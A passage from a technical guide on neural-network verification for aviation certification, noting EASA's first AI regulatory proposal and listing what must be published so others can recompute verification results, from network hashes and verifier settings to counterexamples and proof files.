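EASA has also published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. According to a notice from Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open for consultation*, it covers systems that assist or team with people. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described its latest technical guidance as a "Proposed Issue". An applicant therefore can't rely on a finished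 rule for counting unresolved queries and should agree on one with the authority before the run.

### Checklist for recomputing the result

A reader should be able to reproduce every total from the published files. This requires:

- the network file and its hash, the input scaling, the numerical precision, and whether the highest or lowest score wins
- every region's centre, distance measure, radius and valid input range, or its limits if it is a box
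- how the certifier chose the regions, how many candidates there were, and why any were dropped
- the expected label for each region and where it came from
- the cost matrix, its date, and any changes made after the first results
- the query files, including whether each query is pairwise or exclusion and how it treats ties
- the verifier's version and settings, the hardware, and the time and memory limits, with a note on whether they apply to each query or each region
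- one row for every planned query with its outcome, running time and, if unresolved, the reason
- every counterexample, with its scores on the deployed program and the software versions used for the replay (the 2026 competition fixed ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12)
- the proof files or margin bounds for proven queries, and the results of any second verifier, including disagreements
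- sample sizes, counts and error probabilities for statistical certificates, with the total error probability for any combined claim
- the exact condition or list of boxes for every proof that covers only part of a region
- the numerator and denominator of every percentage
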